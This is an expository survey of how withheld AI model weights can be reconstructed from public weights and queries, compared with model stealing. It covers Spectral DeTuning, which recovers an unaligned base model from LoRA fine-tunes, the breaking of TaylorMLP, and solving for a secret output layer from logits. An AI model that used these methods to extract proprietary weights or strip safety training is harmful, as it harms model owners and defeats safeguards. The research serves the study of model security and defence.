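# Reconstructing a partly withheld AI model from its public weights, and how this compares with model stealing

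## What can be withheld, and what counts as a reconstruction

Reconstructing a partly withheld AI model means using the public part of a trained model to recover or replace the part its owner kept secret. It is closely related to model extraction, also called model stealing, in which an adversary copies a model through access that the owner did not intend for that purpose, most often by sending it inputs and collecting the outputs. In reconstruction, the adversary also has some of the model's weights, rather than only those outputs. How much these weights help depends on which weights are missing and what counts as success.

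### Weights, layers and outputs

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a matrix, adds a constant called a bias to each entry, and applies a fixed non-linear function. The function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix entries and biases are the weights, or parameters. Training sets their values, which then determine what the network computes. Each entry of a layer's output comes from one unit, or neuron. The bottom layers are nearest the input, and the top layers are nearest the output. The vector that one layer passes to the next is called a hidden state.

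A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, write the whole computation in one line:

f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

Here p is the text so far, g is the part of the model that computes the last hidden state, and W is a final matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product W · g(p) is the vector of logits, the raw scores for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In Meta's first LLaMA models, the hidden state has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the logit vector is much longer than the hidden state.

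Few developers train every model from scratch. Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a new, usually much smaller dataset. A base checkpoint is a published model used as the starting point for fine-tuning. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, often on the full probabilities that the other model assigns to possible answers, which carry more information than the correct answer alone.

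### How a model comes to be partly withheld

In the simplest case, a firm downloads a public text encoder such as Google's BERT, adds one classification layer of its own on top, and sells access to the result. Only the top layer is secret. Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models*. They also studied the case where the firm fine-tunes the encoder, so the public copy only approximates the one in use.

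Other owners have to ship the model to a device they do not control. They can place it in a secure enclave, protected hardware whose contents the device's owner cannot read, but enclaves are slow. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) cites a slowdown of up to 50 times for a whole network. Designers therefore shield part of the model and run the rest on ordinary processors, but they disagree about which part. The paper reviews schemes that shield the top layers, the bottom layers, randomly chosen layers in between, the weights of largest magnitude (1% of them in one design), or only the non-linear steps, with the exposed matrices disguised. *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to large language models, for customers such as hospitals that may not send data to an outside service and want to fine-tune the exposed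 layers themselves.

In a third arrangement, nobody holds the whole model, not even its builders. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes strangers pooling their computers to train one large network, with each participant processing a shard, or consecutive block of layers. The motive is commercial, since the group can charge for use of the model and share the revenue if no participant can take a full set of weights.

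Some developers of speech synthesis models remove a working module before release. ByteDance published MegaTTS 3 without the weights of one encoder, citing "security issues", so users can synthesise only voices whose features the company has already computed. Kyutai (2025) held back voice cloning from its own speech model "to prevent abuse", and according to vLLM's usage guide, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, the public version of Mistral's Voxtral also lacks the encoder that cloning needs. These developers withhold a capability, and the remaining model works well without it.

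The last case is incomplete theft, where the owner meant to withhold the whole model but someone obtained part of it. An intruder might copy some files and lose access before getting the others, or read part of a model out of a machine's memory. Queries alone can also expose part of a model. Carlini and colleagues extracted the final matrix W of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, but got none of the layers beneath it. An owner who designs a partition can withhold a part that is hard to replace, whereas in an incomplete theft nobody chooses which part is missing.

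In all five cases, the public part is the weights the adversary holds, even if they were not released publicly, and the withheld part is the remaining weights.

### Three standards of success

"Recovering" a model can mean quite different things. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, order the possible goals from strictest to loosest. At the top is exact extraction, a copy with the same architecture and the same value for every weight. They call this a strawman, because for many networks no amount of input and output can single out one set of weights. Functionally equivalent extraction asks only that copy and original give the same output on every possible input. Fidelity extraction asks for agreement on inputs from some chosen distribution, and so comes as a percentage:

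fidelity = probability that copy(x) = original(x)

Task accuracy extraction ignores the original's answers and looks at the right ones:

accuracy = probability that copy(x) = the correct answer for x

There are three standards for reconstructing a partly withheld model. Exact recovery means finding the withheld weights, up to changes that do not affect the model's function. A functional copy has different weights but behaves like the original. The loosest standard is scoring well on a task, and a reconstruction can meet it while behaving differently from the original on inputs the task does not test.

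Accuracy and fidelity are different goals whenever the original makes mistakes. Suppose the original classifies 90 out of 100 images correctly. A copy with perfect fidelity gets the same ten wrong, while a copy that gets all 100 right has a fidelity of only 90%. An adversary who steals a model to use or sell it wants accuracy, but one who plans to study the copy to attack the original, for example by looking for inputs that fool it, needs the copy to reproduce the errors too.

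Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard in general (no known method does it efficiently in the worst case), even when both sets of weights are known. In practice, researchers measure agreement on a sample of inputs. The same researchers also found a limit to how closely a copy trained to imitate a model can match it. On Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small clothing images, the copy agreed with the original on 93.4% of the test set when its random starting weights and order of training data differed from the original's. Matching both raised agreement to only 93.7%, because graphics processors add irregularities of their own. On uniformly random inputs, with nothing matched, agreement was about 60%. An adversary who fills a gap by retraining should therefore expect a functional copy at best, and less agreement the further the inputs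 are from ordinary data. Identical behaviour on every input requires some way of computing the weights directly.

### Why exact recovery is only up to symmetry

The qualification "up to changes that leave the function the same" matters more than it may seem. Take a network with one input, two ReLU units and one output:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 2) + 1·ReLU(4 − x)

At x = 2 the first unit gives 2 and the second gives 2, so the output is 3·2 + 2 = 8. Swapping the two units only reorders a sum, and the output is still 8 there and unchanged everywhere else. Now double the first unit's input weight and bias and halve its output weight:

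f(x) = 1.5·ReLU(4x − 4) + 1·ReLU(4 − x)

At x = 2 the first unit now gives 4, and 1.5·4 + 2 is 8 again. The output stays the same at every x because ReLU(a·z) = a·ReLU(z) for any positive a, so dividing the next weight by a cancels the scaling. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) notes that a network's output layer can't be rescaled this way, since no later layer can undo the change.

A layer of ten units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and each unit can also be rescaled by a continuous range of factors. No query can distinguish these versions. For some ReLU networks, reordering and rescaling are the only changes that queries can't detect, but *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that other networks allow more. For example, if no input switches a unit on, its outgoing weights can have any values.

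Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have richer symmetries. Their attention layers work out how strongly each token should draw on the others by multiplying two transformed versions of the hidden states, made with a "query" matrix and a "key" matrix (no relation to the queries an adversary sends). Because only the product matters, the query matrix can be multiplied by any invertible matrix as long as the key matrix is adjusted by the inverse. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes this freedom for every attention head, along with a similar one for the matrices that carry the head's output. Rotary position embedding, which marks word order in Llama-style models, rules out many of the query–key changes, but *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that it still allows simple rescaling. For grouped-query attention, a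 common variant in which several heads share keys and values, *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves, under mild-looking conditions on the matrices, that these invertible changes account for all the equivalent settings.

A recovered model is still just as useful, since every version computes the same thing. But comparing recovered and true weights number by number is the wrong test. Carlini and colleagues first solve for the transformation that best aligns their extracted matrix with the real one, then measure the error.

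Public weights can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the adversary attacking the two-unit network has the bottom layer, and so knows that the units are ReLU(2x − 2) and ReLU(4 − x), in that order. Only the output weights a and b are missing. An output of 8 at x = 2 gives 2a + 2b = 8, an output of 13 at x = 3 gives 4a + b = 13, and the only solution is a = 3, b = 1. The same contrast appears in full-size models. Carlini and colleagues prove that they cannot determine W exactly when every layer below it is secret, whereas Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues show that logits determine the last layer completely when the encoder is public and unchanged.

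### What the adversary has to work with

Reconstruction differs from model stealing in that the adversary already knows some of the model's weights. Someone who has these weights usually knows the architecture too. Huang and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the shape of the secret layers, and Zhang and colleagues argue that it can be inferred from the exposed layers or from the model's answers.

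Queries are the next resource, and their value depends on what the model returns. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish replies that reveal only the winning label, the label with its confidence score, the top few scores, all the scores, or the raw logits. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 popular Android apps and found that all of them returned only a label. With a partly withheld model, an attacker may also be able to query the secret part directly. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, the adversary can record the vector that the enclave passes to the exposed layers, and so collect the withheld module's outputs instead of inferring them from the finished text.

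An adversary who can only query the model has black-box access. One who can also see part of the weights has grey-box access, as Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues use the term. *Towards Reverse Engineering of Language Models* (Ti, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "grey-box" for an interface that exposes intermediate information, such as probabilities, but no weights.

A related public model can matter as much as the public part of the withheld model itself. If the private model began as a public base checkpoint, the adversary can download that checkpoint and use its weights as close approximations of the missing ones. Zhang and colleagues criticize the security evaluations of earlier enclave designs for leaving this out and assuming that the exposed layers reveal little more than a black-box interface would.

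That leaves data and the compute to train on it. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, a study of black-box attacks, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) found that access to data like the original model's training data mattered more than any other factor, including how cleverly the queries were chosen. Random inputs are a poor substitute because, by their estimate, a random input has a 0.00001% chance of resembling real data for models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

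### Two ratios, and what to compare them with

Huang and colleagues measure a reconstruction by what they call the distillation ratio, here the recovery ratio:

recovery ratio = expected score of the reconstructed model ÷ expected score of the original

The expectation in the numerator averages over the attack data and the random starting values of the replaced layers, as well as over the test questions. When there are several benchmarks, the final figure is the mean of their ratios. The ratio can exceed 100% on a benchmark if retraining happens to improve the model there.

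Long and colleagues ask about price. Their excludability ratio, here the cost ratio, is

cost ratio = compute needed to obtain an equivalent model ÷ compute needed to train the original

where the upper figure includes whatever the adversary spent on taking part in the shared training as well as any training afterwards. Near zero, the withholding protects nothing. Near one, the thief might as well have trained a model. The recovery ratio describes quality for a given effort, and the cost ratio describes the effort for a given quality, so a low recovery ratio may only mean that the attacker stopped early. The cost ratio has a blind spot of its own in counting nothing but compute. Jagielski and colleagues remark that finding a good architecture and training method often costs more than the final training run, and a thief may get that work free. In the scheme of Long and colleagues the omission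 does little harm, because the architecture and data can be open anyway.

Neither number means much without a baseline. An attacker with no weights still scores above zero, because random guessing on a balanced classification task is right half the time with two classes and a third of the time with three. When Huang and colleagues withheld every layer and let the attacker train a randomly initialised replacement, the average recovery ratio was still between 22% and 26%, nearly all of it from tests where random guesses are often right. A reconstruction that uses the public part is evidence that the public part helped only if it beats that figure. Zhang and colleagues compared stolen copies with two baselines, one where the whole model was shielded and one where the attacker held all the weights. Against the enclave designs they tested, stolen copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies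 made with the whole model shielded. An attacker holding all the weights reached 4.24 times, so those designs gave very little protection. *Gecko* (2026), which proposes a private-inference system with a public image encoder, also examines whether its public components help an attacker beyond ordinary black-box access.

The other comparison is with training from scratch. Without it, an attack can look much more successful than it was. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram pictures, which had 84.2% accuracy. Their best copy from a limited number of queries reached 64.5%, a recovery ratio of about 77%. But the same training method reached 62.5%, or about 74%, using ordinary public labels and no access to the classifier, so the attacker could have achieved nearly all of the apparent recovery without the attack.

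Shafran and colleagues compare the cost of querying a model with the cost of labelling data. At Amazon's price of four cents an image, labelling all 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 costs $2,400. An attack that needs 20 million artificial queries therefore saves money only if each answer costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who already has 3,000 suitable photographs could pay up to 80 cents an answer without exceeding $2,400, but could also have those photographs labelled at four cents each, for $120, without querying the model.

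## What the released numbers alone reveal about the missing ones

An adversary who cannot query the full model has only its public weights, and those do not determine the missing ones. In the earlier two-unit network, two outputs were enough to determine that the missing output weights were 3 and 1. Without any outputs, the adversary cannot rule out any pair, because 3 and 1, −7 and 0.2, and every other pair all give a network that runs. A missing transformer layer is larger, but any matrices of the right shape would likewise give a model that runs.

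### Why many completions remain

The adversary also knows that the original model worked well. This rules out almost every way of filling the gap, since random matrices would produce nonsense, but many remain. Some of these compute the same function with different weights. For example, each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block (or MLP), which expands the hidden state into a longer vector, applies a non-linear function, and shrinks the result back. If the whole block is missing, its internal units could have been in any order without changing the output. Exact recovery ignores differences due to such symmetries, but not those that come from training.

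Training by stochastic gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats one step:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · ∇L(θ(t); ξ(t))

Here θ is the full set of weights, η the step size, L the loss (a measure of the model's error) and ξ(t) the batch of examples drawn at step t. A weight's final value is therefore its random starting value plus the sum of its updates. Developers normally draw the starting values of different layers independently, so before training the public layers carry no information about the withheld ones. Training then makes the layers' weights depend on one another, because each layer's updates depend on what all the others compute. But many different sets of weights would work together, and a different random start or order of batches would have produced a different set.

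Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) likewise argue in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* that finding the exact weights is intuitively infeasible, even for an adversary with unlimited computing power, if the training involved randomness and the adversary has no access to the data. An adversary who had the data, the code and the random seed could repeat the training at its full original cost. Even then, irregularities in how graphics processors calculate would prevent an exact match, as they did when Jagielski and colleagues tried to reproduce a small classifier.

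This argument concerns what the public layers determine. They might still make some values much likelier than others, and that is an empirical matter.

### What lossless compression measures

Compression software shortens a file by exploiting regularities in it, so the size of a compressed model says something about how regular its weights are. The standard measure is Shannon entropy, the average number of bits needed to record one value:

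H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over the possible values v, and p(v) is how often each occurs. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to guess.

Most current language models store each weight in a 16-bit format called BFloat16, with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction (the mantissa):

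weight = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction

The weight 0.15625, for example, is 2⁻³ × 1.25, where the exponent gives the rough size and the fraction gives the digits. In *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) measured the sign, exponent and fraction separately in recent language models. The sign and fraction were nearly incompressible, but the 8-bit exponent had an entropy of only about 2.6 bits, and only about 40 of its 256 possible values occurred. By recoding the exponents, they shrank 15 models to between 10.87 and 11.49 bits per weight, and Llama-3.1-405B from 812 to 551 gigabytes, without changing any outputs.

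Later measurements agree. *ZipServ* (2026) reports an exponent entropy of 2.57 to 2.74 bits for three language models, which implies a limit of about 10.6 bits per weight. *NeuralZip* (Bravo, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) reports a somewhat wider range for the exponent, 2.69 to 3.35 bits, and 6.97 of a possible 7 bits for the fraction.

With 10.6 bits of uncertainty per weight, guessing one weight is like picking from about 1,550 equally likely values instead of 65,536. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a common size in language models, this still leaves 178 million bits (about 22 megabytes) to find, nearly 17 million of them for the signs alone.

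The missing third gives an adversary little help in recovering the withheld weights. Exponents compress well because trained weights are mostly small and cluster around zero. In *To Compress or Not?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the way training adds up many noisy updates. From the resulting distribution alone, they derive an exponent entropy between 1.6 and 2.67 bits in the bell-curve case. Independent random draws from a single bell curve would have an exponent entropy of about 2.5 bits, nearly what people measure in real models. So most of the saving reflects the spread of the values, and an adversary who knows the spread knows roughly how large a missing weight is likely to be but not its sign or its digits. The spread isn't particular to the secret model either. When Bravo and colleagues compressed models with code tables prepared from a different model, the stored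 exponents took up only 0.01 to 4.90 percentage points more of their original size.

These figures also don't prove that a missing layer is unpredictable. Entropy computed from a count of values ignores their positions. If one layer were an exact copy of another, both would have the same count and the same 10.6 bits per weight, yet anyone who had one would have the other. Ruling this out requires testing for dependence between weights. Bravo and colleagues did a little of this by coding neighbouring exponents together. Coding them in pairs saved between 0.007 and 0.235 bits per exponent, and coding them in fours saved between 0.016 and 0.429. The size of one weight is therefore little help in predicting the size of the next, at least in the models tested. The test does not cover dependence between one layer and the next, which is what the adversary would need.

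The count is also too strict for someone who wants only a functional copy, not the original file. Lossless compression has to preserve every bit, including final digits that hardly affect the output, whereas developers routinely round weights to 8 or 4 bits. Zhang, Sui and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks understate the damage from rounding. They cite a fall from 1293 to 1277 in human ratings of Llama-3.1-405B on coding after rounding to 8 bits, but that is a small loss for removing half the bits. At 4 bits per weight, the same matrix still needs 67 million bits.

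### Predicting weights from their neighbours

An older result seems to contradict all this. In the best case reported in *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013) predicted more than 95% of a network's weights from the rest with no loss of accuracy.

They relied on a property of image models. A unit in the bottom layer has one weight per pixel of the patch it looks at, and those weights, laid out as a picture, usually form a smooth pattern such as a soft edge. Neighbouring weights are similar, so a few of them suffice to fill in the rest. The prediction formula is a standard one called kernel ridge regression:

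predicted weights = kᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ · known weights

K contains the expected similarity between each pair of known positions, k contains the similarity between known and unknown positions, and λ is a small number that keeps the result stable. For images, the similarity falls with distance as exp(−distance²/2σ²), where σ sets how smooth the pattern should be. Suppose the weights at pixels 0 and 2 of a row are 0.30 and 0.50, with σ equal to one pixel and λ equal to zero. The formula multiplies each weight by 0.53 and adds the results, so the prediction for pixel 1 is 0.43.

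The conditions matter more than the headline figure. The known weights were a random sample from within each unit, so part of every unit's pattern was known. An adversary who lacks an entire layer has no known weights there to interpolate between. Denil and colleagues also trained the known weights with the prediction already in place, so the network learned to do well with predictable weights. Restoring an ordinary finished network after deleting most of it is a different task, which they only illustrate by refilling trained image features from a sample. In deeper layers, where there is no image structure to guarantee smoothness, they had to estimate the similarities from data by first training each layer separately. They never predicted the final classification layer.

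The results were also weaker outside the best case. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 needed to learn a quarter of its weights to keep its accuracy, and a single-layer image model could have somewhat more than half of its weights predicted. The work showed that networks have more adjustable numbers than they need, but it gives little reason to think that a missing layer of a modern language model can be worked out from the others.

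Eight years later, Knyazev, Drozdzal and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter Prediction for Unseen Deep Architectures*, trained a network to predict other networks' weights from a description of their architecture, without any known weights. In less than a second it produced all 24 million weights of a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, which then scored 60% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10%. The predicted weights worked to some degree, but they did not reproduce any original model's weights, since the method had no particular trained ResNet-50 to recover.

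### Refilling a lost stage

The closest modern experiment comes from people with no interest in theft. When many separate machines train one language model, a machine that drops out can take its block of layers, called a stage, with it. The usual remedy is a backup copy. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, tried to do without one by filling the hole with an average of the two neighbouring stages:

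W(i) = [ω(i−1) · W(i−1) + ω(i+1) · W(i+1)] ÷ [ω(i−1) + ω(i+1)]

Each ω is the squared size of that neighbour's latest gradient, so a stage that is still changing quickly counts for more. Training then continues from the patched model.

An average of two layers can stand in for a third because neighbouring layers do partly overlapping work. Each transformer layer adds a correction to the hidden state and leaves the rest of it alone, so the next layer receives a similar vector. For the same reason, models often still work after a layer is removed. In a comparison on a model with 500 million weights, refilling the stage with random numbers worked worst, copying the previous stage worked much better, and averaging worked better still, especially with the gradient weighting.

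The patched models still needed extra training. The training times and time per step that Blagoev and colleagues give for this model imply that a run with no lost stages needed about 10,000 steps to reach a set level of error. With a 5% chance of losing a stage each hour, the averaging method needed about 14,500 steps, rising to 16,000 at 10% and 22,000 at 16%. At 5%, a run of 368 hours would lose a stage about 18 times or more, so a single repair added far fewer than the 4,500 extra steps.

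Blagoev and colleagues also trained a larger model, with 1.5 billion weights, for 30,000 steps at the highest failure rate. On a collection of web pages, the patched model reached a perplexity of 17.59, against 16.07 for a model that had lost nothing. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They note that the two models performed similarly despite "drastically different" weights. This is direct evidence for the many completions described above, and it means that good performance does not show that the missing weights have been recovered.

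The result is encouraging for an adversary in that a missing stage's neighbours provide a much better starting point than random numbers. But the experiment can't show how much retraining a finished model would then need, because the patched models were still in training and every other stage could adapt to the patch. The method fails when two adjacent stages are missing, because each then lacks a neighbour on one side to average. It also does badly on the first and last stages, whose work differs from that of the middle ones. An extended version handles these by swapping the order of the end stages with their neighbours for half of the training data, so that each learns to do the other's work, and by keeping spare copies of the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. An adversary can't rely on this version, because an owner who wants to withhold layers will not have taken these steps.

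### A base model that its fine-tunes give away

In the cases so far, the owner has only left numbers out. Sometimes an owner also publishes numbers computed from the secret ones, and the adversary may be able to use these to recover the secret numbers.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. It leaves each original matrix W as it was and adds the product of two thin matrices:

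W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the chosen rank is 16, then B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. Their product BA is the same size as W, but each of its rows is a combination of the 16 rows of A. Developers usually add BA to W and publish only the resulting matrix, so people who download it can't see W and BA separately.

One such release keeps W hidden. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 matrix of that size has about 131,000 degrees of freedom, or 16 × (4,096 + 4,096 − 16). With one fine-tune, the adversary has 16.8 million known numbers and 16.9 million unknowns. Each additional fine-tune of the same base provides another 16.8 million numbers but adds only 131,000 unknowns, because all the fine-tunes share W. If the owner publishes five, the adversary has 83.9 million known numbers and 17.4 million unknowns.

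Having more released numbers than unknowns does not guarantee that W can be recovered. Two fine-tunes give 33.6 million numbers for 17.0 million unknowns, but subtracting one from the other removes W and leaves the difference of two rank-16 matrices, which can be split into two such matrices in infinitely many ways. A third fine-tune removes the ambiguity in principle, provided the three changes point in unrelated directions, because the first change is then the only part common to its differences from the other two.

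Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, turned this into a practical method called Spectral DeTuning. It looks for one shared matrix W and a separate low-rank change Mᵢ for each fine-tune, so as to minimise

Σᵢ ‖W′ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², with the rank of each Mᵢ at most r

Solving for W and the Mᵢ together is hard, but finding either is easy when the other is fixed. The method starts with the average of the fine-tunes as a guess for W. It subtracts this guess from each fine-tune and uses the singular value decomposition, a standard procedure, to find the best rank-r approximation of what is left, which becomes Mᵢ. It then subtracts each Mᵢ from its fine-tune, averages the results to get a better W, and repeats both steps.

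A small example shows why this converges. Suppose three fine-tunes of a 3 by 3 matrix each add 1 to a different diagonal entry. Their average is too high by 1/3 in each diagonal entry. Subtracting the average from the first fine-tune leaves 2/3 in the entry that fine-tune changed and −1/3 in the other two, and the best rank-one approximation of this difference keeps only the 2/3. Subtracting that approximation from the first fine-tune leaves a matrix that is too high by 1/3 in one entry. Correcting the other two fine-tunes the same way and averaging all three results reduces the error in each diagonal entry to 1/9. The next round reduces it to 1/27, and each further round divides it by three again.

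High ranks slow the procedure, so Horwitz and colleagues begin with rank one and raise the limit whenever progress stalls. With this schedule, over 95% of the layers of the image generator Stable Diffusion reached an error of 10⁻¹⁶ or less, compared with fewer than 40% without it. The adversary can work out the ranks by comparing enough pairs of fine-tuned models, because the difference between two models has a rank no greater than the sum of the ranks of their individual updates.

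They tested the method on public base models so they could check the answers. The errors below are typical squared errors per weight.

| Base model | Fine-tunes used | Rank | Error from plain averaging | Error from Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (image classifier) | 5 | 16 | 10⁻⁵·² | 10⁻¹⁵·⁹ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 32 | 10⁻⁷·⁵ | 10⁻¹⁷·⁸ |
| Mistral-7B, instruction fine-tunes | 12 | 64 | 10⁻⁹·³ | 10⁻¹⁶·⁵ |
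| Mistral-7B, preference fine-tunes | 8 | 64 | 10⁻¹⁰·⁸ | 10⁻²²·¹ |

The Stable Diffusion fine-tunes came from a public marketplace, and hobbyists had made them for their own purposes. Recovering Mistral-7B took under five minutes on a cluster of desktop graphics cards. The recovery is exact and needs no queries or training data. It defeats the plausible policy of releasing several safety-trained versions of a model while withholding the base model that has had no safety training.

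The method works only if there are enough fine-tunes of the same base and their changes are low-rank. In one series with five fine-tunes of the vision model, the error rose from 10⁻¹⁵·⁶ at rank 8 to 10⁻⁴·⁸ at rank 32, no better than averaging had achieved at rank 16. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight without a low-rank limit, and Horwitz and colleagues leave that case open as probably the hardest. At the time, they knew of no developer that had published several LoRA-aligned versions of one secret base, and of no defence against the method. An owner can't recall fine-tunes that people have already downloaded.

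### Publishing weights in disguise

*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposed TaylorMLP, a scheme in which developers deliberately release transformed weights. Users could run a model on their own machines and keep their data private, but it would run slowly, and they would not have the original weights. To run it at full speed, they would have to ask the developer for the originals.

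The scheme works on the feed-forward blocks. One output of such a block is

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · Act(zⱼ + bⱼ) + cᵢ

where z comes from a first matrix that stays public, Act is a smooth activation function, and the weights w, the biases b and the constants c are secret. A Taylor series approximates a smooth function near a chosen point by a polynomial, whose coefficients depend on the function's derivatives at that point. TaylorMLP expands Act around a published point z₀ and multiplies the secret weights into the coefficients. Beyond the constant term, the released numbers are

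Θᵢⱼ,ₙ = wᵢⱼ · Act⁽ⁿ⁾(sⱼ) ÷ n!, with sⱼ = z₀ⱼ + bⱼ

where Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative. A user computes the output from powers of (z − z₀) and never needs w or b. The extra terms also cause the intended delay. Llama-3-8B matched its original accuracy with terms up to the fourth power and ran 4.3 times slower. Mistral-7B needed terms up to the eighth and ran 8.7 times slower.

Wang and colleagues asserted that nobody could feasibly reconstruct the weights from these coefficients. In their tests, they replaced the secret weights with random ones and retrained the models. Fine-tuning on four question sets left Mistral-7B with an average accuracy of 8%, down from 46%. Distilling Llama-3-8B on web text left it with a perplexity above 250, compared with about 13 for the original. Both attacks started from random weights and so ignored the coefficients. Wang and colleagues showed that these two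 ways of retraining fail, but they did not test the obvious alternative of solving the equations.

Yang, Tang and colleagues solved them. Each secret weight appears in several coefficients, multiplied by a different derivative each time, so dividing one coefficient by another cancels the weight:

(a! · Θᵢⱼ,ₐ) ÷ (b! · Θᵢⱼ,ᵦ) = Act⁽ᵃ⁾(sⱼ) ÷ Act⁽ᵇ⁾(sⱼ)

Here a and b are two different orders of derivative. The left side is public, and the only unknown on the right is sⱼ. Suppose that Act(s) = s³, and that the first two coefficients are 54 and 18. They equal 3ws² and 3ws, so dividing the first by the second gives s = 3, and then w = 2. The same principle applies to the activation functions in real language models, but they need a numerical solver instead of division.

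On six models from the OPT and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 13 billion weights, the attack recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the protected weights to within 1% of their true values. It missed the rest because some ratios of derivatives are numerically unstable. Attacking the largest model took 571 seconds on an ordinary computer without a graphics card, which would cost about $0.22 in rental fees. TaylorMLP publishes several numbers for each weight it hides, so the attacker doesn't face the shortage of information that protects a missing layer.

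### Three games, and the weakest promise

Yang, Tang and colleagues blame the failure partly on nobody having stated precisely what TaylorMLP was supposed to prevent. They borrow a method from cryptography, in which designers describe security as a game and call a scheme secure if no efficient adversary wins it with more than a negligible advantage.

In the weight-recovery game, the adversary receives the released version of a model and must produce the original weights, to within some small distance. In the efficient-inference game, the adversary receives the released version and an input, and must produce the output that the released version would give, using less computation than running it. This game matters most for a scheme meant to slow unauthorised users down. The third game tests whether the release leaks any information about the original weights. The adversary receives two sets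 of original weights trained on the same data, plus a release made from one of them, and must tell which set it came from.

A scheme that is secure in either of the last two games is also secure against weight recovery, because an adversary who could recover the weights could win both games. They could win the first of these by running the weights at full speed, and the second by comparing them with the two candidates. The proof for the first assumes that recovering the weights and running them once takes less time than a single run of the slow version. Ten minutes of recovery doesn't meet that condition for one short answer, but an attacker recovers the weights only once and then saves time on every later answer, so the conclusion holds in practice.

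The indistinguishability game may be too strict. A usable release has to give the same outputs as its original, and two separately trained models will usually give different outputs on some inputs. An adversary with both candidates can therefore run them and the release on the same inputs and see which candidate's outputs match. No working release seems able to pass unless the game limits computing so tightly that the adversary can't run the models.

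Weight recovery has the opposite fault, because a scheme can meet this standard without protecting much. When the release reveals little about the weights, the randomness of training already makes exact recovery unlikely. Yang, Tang and colleagues mention an adversary who rounds the released weights so that the model needs less computation, which could defeat the delay without recovering anything. A more extreme case uses the rescaling symmetry of a ReLU network. An owner could rescale every hidden unit by a secret positive factor and publish the result. Nobody could ever work out the original weights, but everyone who downloaded the file would have the complete model at full speed.

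## Solving for a withheld layer from its inputs and outputs

An adversary who can query the full model can use its replies as well as the public weights, because each reply gives an equation that the withheld weights must satisfy. Whether the adversary can solve these equations depends mostly on how much of the withheld part's inputs and outputs they can see.

### A secret final layer above public ones

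The easiest case is a secret linear layer at the top. The adversary runs the public layers on some text to compute the hidden state h, sends the same text to the full model, and reads the logits z = Wh. Suppose h has two entries, and let w = (w₁, w₂) be the row of W that produces one of the logits. If h = (1, 0) gives a logit of 2, then w₁ = 2. If h = (1, 1) gives 5, then w₁ + w₂ = 5, so w = (2, 3).

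Solving for a row with n entries requires n linearly independent hidden states, plus one more if the layer also has a bias. The number of rows doesn't affect how many queries are needed, because every reply contains one equation for each row. The smallest of the first LLaMA models has a hidden width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so its final matrix has 131 million weights, and 4,096 suitable queries determine them all.

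Earlier attacks on a single layer changed one entry of its input at a time. This is impractical with text, because the adversary would have to find a sentence that produces a chosen hidden state. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues showed that the adversary needs to know the hidden states but doesn't need to choose them, because randomly drawn vectors are linearly independent with probability one. In practice, they send more queries than the minimum and solve by least squares, since rounding errors can make the smallest possible system unstable.

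Many services return probabilities instead of logits. The softmax function gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by the same amount, so the absolute level of the logits is lost. Differences survive:

log pᵢ − log p₁ = (wᵢ − w₁) · h + (bᵢ − b₁)

The adversary can therefore solve for the difference between each row and the first and set the first row to zero. The resulting layer gives the same probabilities as the original on every input, so this still counts as exact recovery up to symmetry.

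Labels are much less informative, because a label shows only which logit was largest. Suppose one class has the weights (2, 3) and a competing class has (0, 0). Each label then shows whether 2h₁ + 3h₂ is positive, and the weights (4, 6) would produce the same labels everywhere. The adversary can closely locate the boundary between the classes with enough labels near it, but cannot recover the model's confidence from any number of labels.

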